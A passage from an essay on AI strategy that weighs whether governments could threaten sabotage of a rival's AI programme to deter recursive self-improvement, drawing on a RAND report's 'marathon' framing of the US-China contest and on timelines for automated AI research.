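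Governments could also come to care less about building AGI first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) criticises the belief that the United States and China are in "a sprint toward a clear finish line", won by the first country to build AGI. It describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts generally consider application and diffusion as important as having the best model. Factories and hospitals can adopt AI without anyone starting a recursion, so a government that saw the contest this way would expect to lose little by staying behind the line.

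An announcement that recursion justified sabotage would have the opposite effect, since everyone would take it to mean that the most important contest was in the laboratory. A government could soften that message by promising not to attack a rival's AI programme unless the rival began a recursion. That would turn part of Mazarr's pledge into the assurance that any red line needs. He would probably object that nobody could tell when a rival had met the condition, since he sees no obvious threshold for an attack.

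Resilience may also come too late to affect the first attempt. Protecting power grids and computer networks across a whole country would probably take many years, but when OpenAI announced its research intern, its deadline for an automated researcher was eighteen months away.
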